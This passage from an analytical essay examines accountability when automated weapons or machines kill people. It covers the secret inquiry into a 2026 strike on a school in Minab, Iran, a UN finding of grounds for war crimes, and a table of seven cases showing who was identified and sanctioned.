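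Besides limiting accountability, the secrecy kept commanders who were still bombing Iran from learning from the investigation. Investigators interviewed service members who took part in the strike, but Central Command allowed only a handful of officers to see what they said. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the result afterwards, not in whether a human or a machine decides.

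In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strikes on the school and on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) adds that the mission rejected the idea that the missile was meant for a neighbouring military site. This is consistent with the account of old intelligence, because people can deliberately aim at a building they wrongly believe is a naval base. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would use, and the reported finding concerns a state rather than a particular officer.

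Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". That seems right on the evidence so far. If the warnings existed and commanders ignored them, someone was responsible for the mistake, and the Pentagon very likely knows who.

### Names, records and sanctions

The results for individuals are as follows:

| Case | Person identified in public | Record available | Sanction |
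|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | Nobody who fired or gave orders | Data recorder, wreckage and witness statements, with a published British summary | None made public |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Nobody who fired or gave orders | Very little published | None made public |
| Dallas, 2016 | The police chief who approved the plan | The chief's own statements, plus secret grand jury evidence | None, because the grand jury declined to indict |
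| Uber test car, 2018 | The safety driver | Car data, cabin video and streaming records | Probation for the driver, no charge against the company |
| Bakhmut, about 2024 | Nobody who launched the drones | A drone maker's account | None known |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Nobody | Wreckage and readable software | None known |
| Minab, 2026 | Nobody who approved the strike | An unpublished military report | None made public |

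In the seven cases, one person was convicted of a crime, and she was at the controls of a civilian machine with a camera pointed at her face. Seven cases are too few to show that good records mostly get operators convicted. Even if they were a random sample, one conviction in seven would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate between about 0.4% and 58%. They are far from random, because they are all famous, most of them for something unusual. There is no inquiry when a robot kills nobody or, in many wars, when it kills somebody in a place without journalists.

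The entries for military cases also include only public information. Armies often keep their inquiries secret, sometimes for good reasons, such as hiding a Patriot system's weaknesses from an enemy. The US Army certainly knew which crew shot down the Tornado, and Central Command has interviewed people involved in the Minab strike. Either could have identified a responsible person and put a reprimand in their personnel file without disclosing it, so the last column may well understate how often soldiers face consequences.
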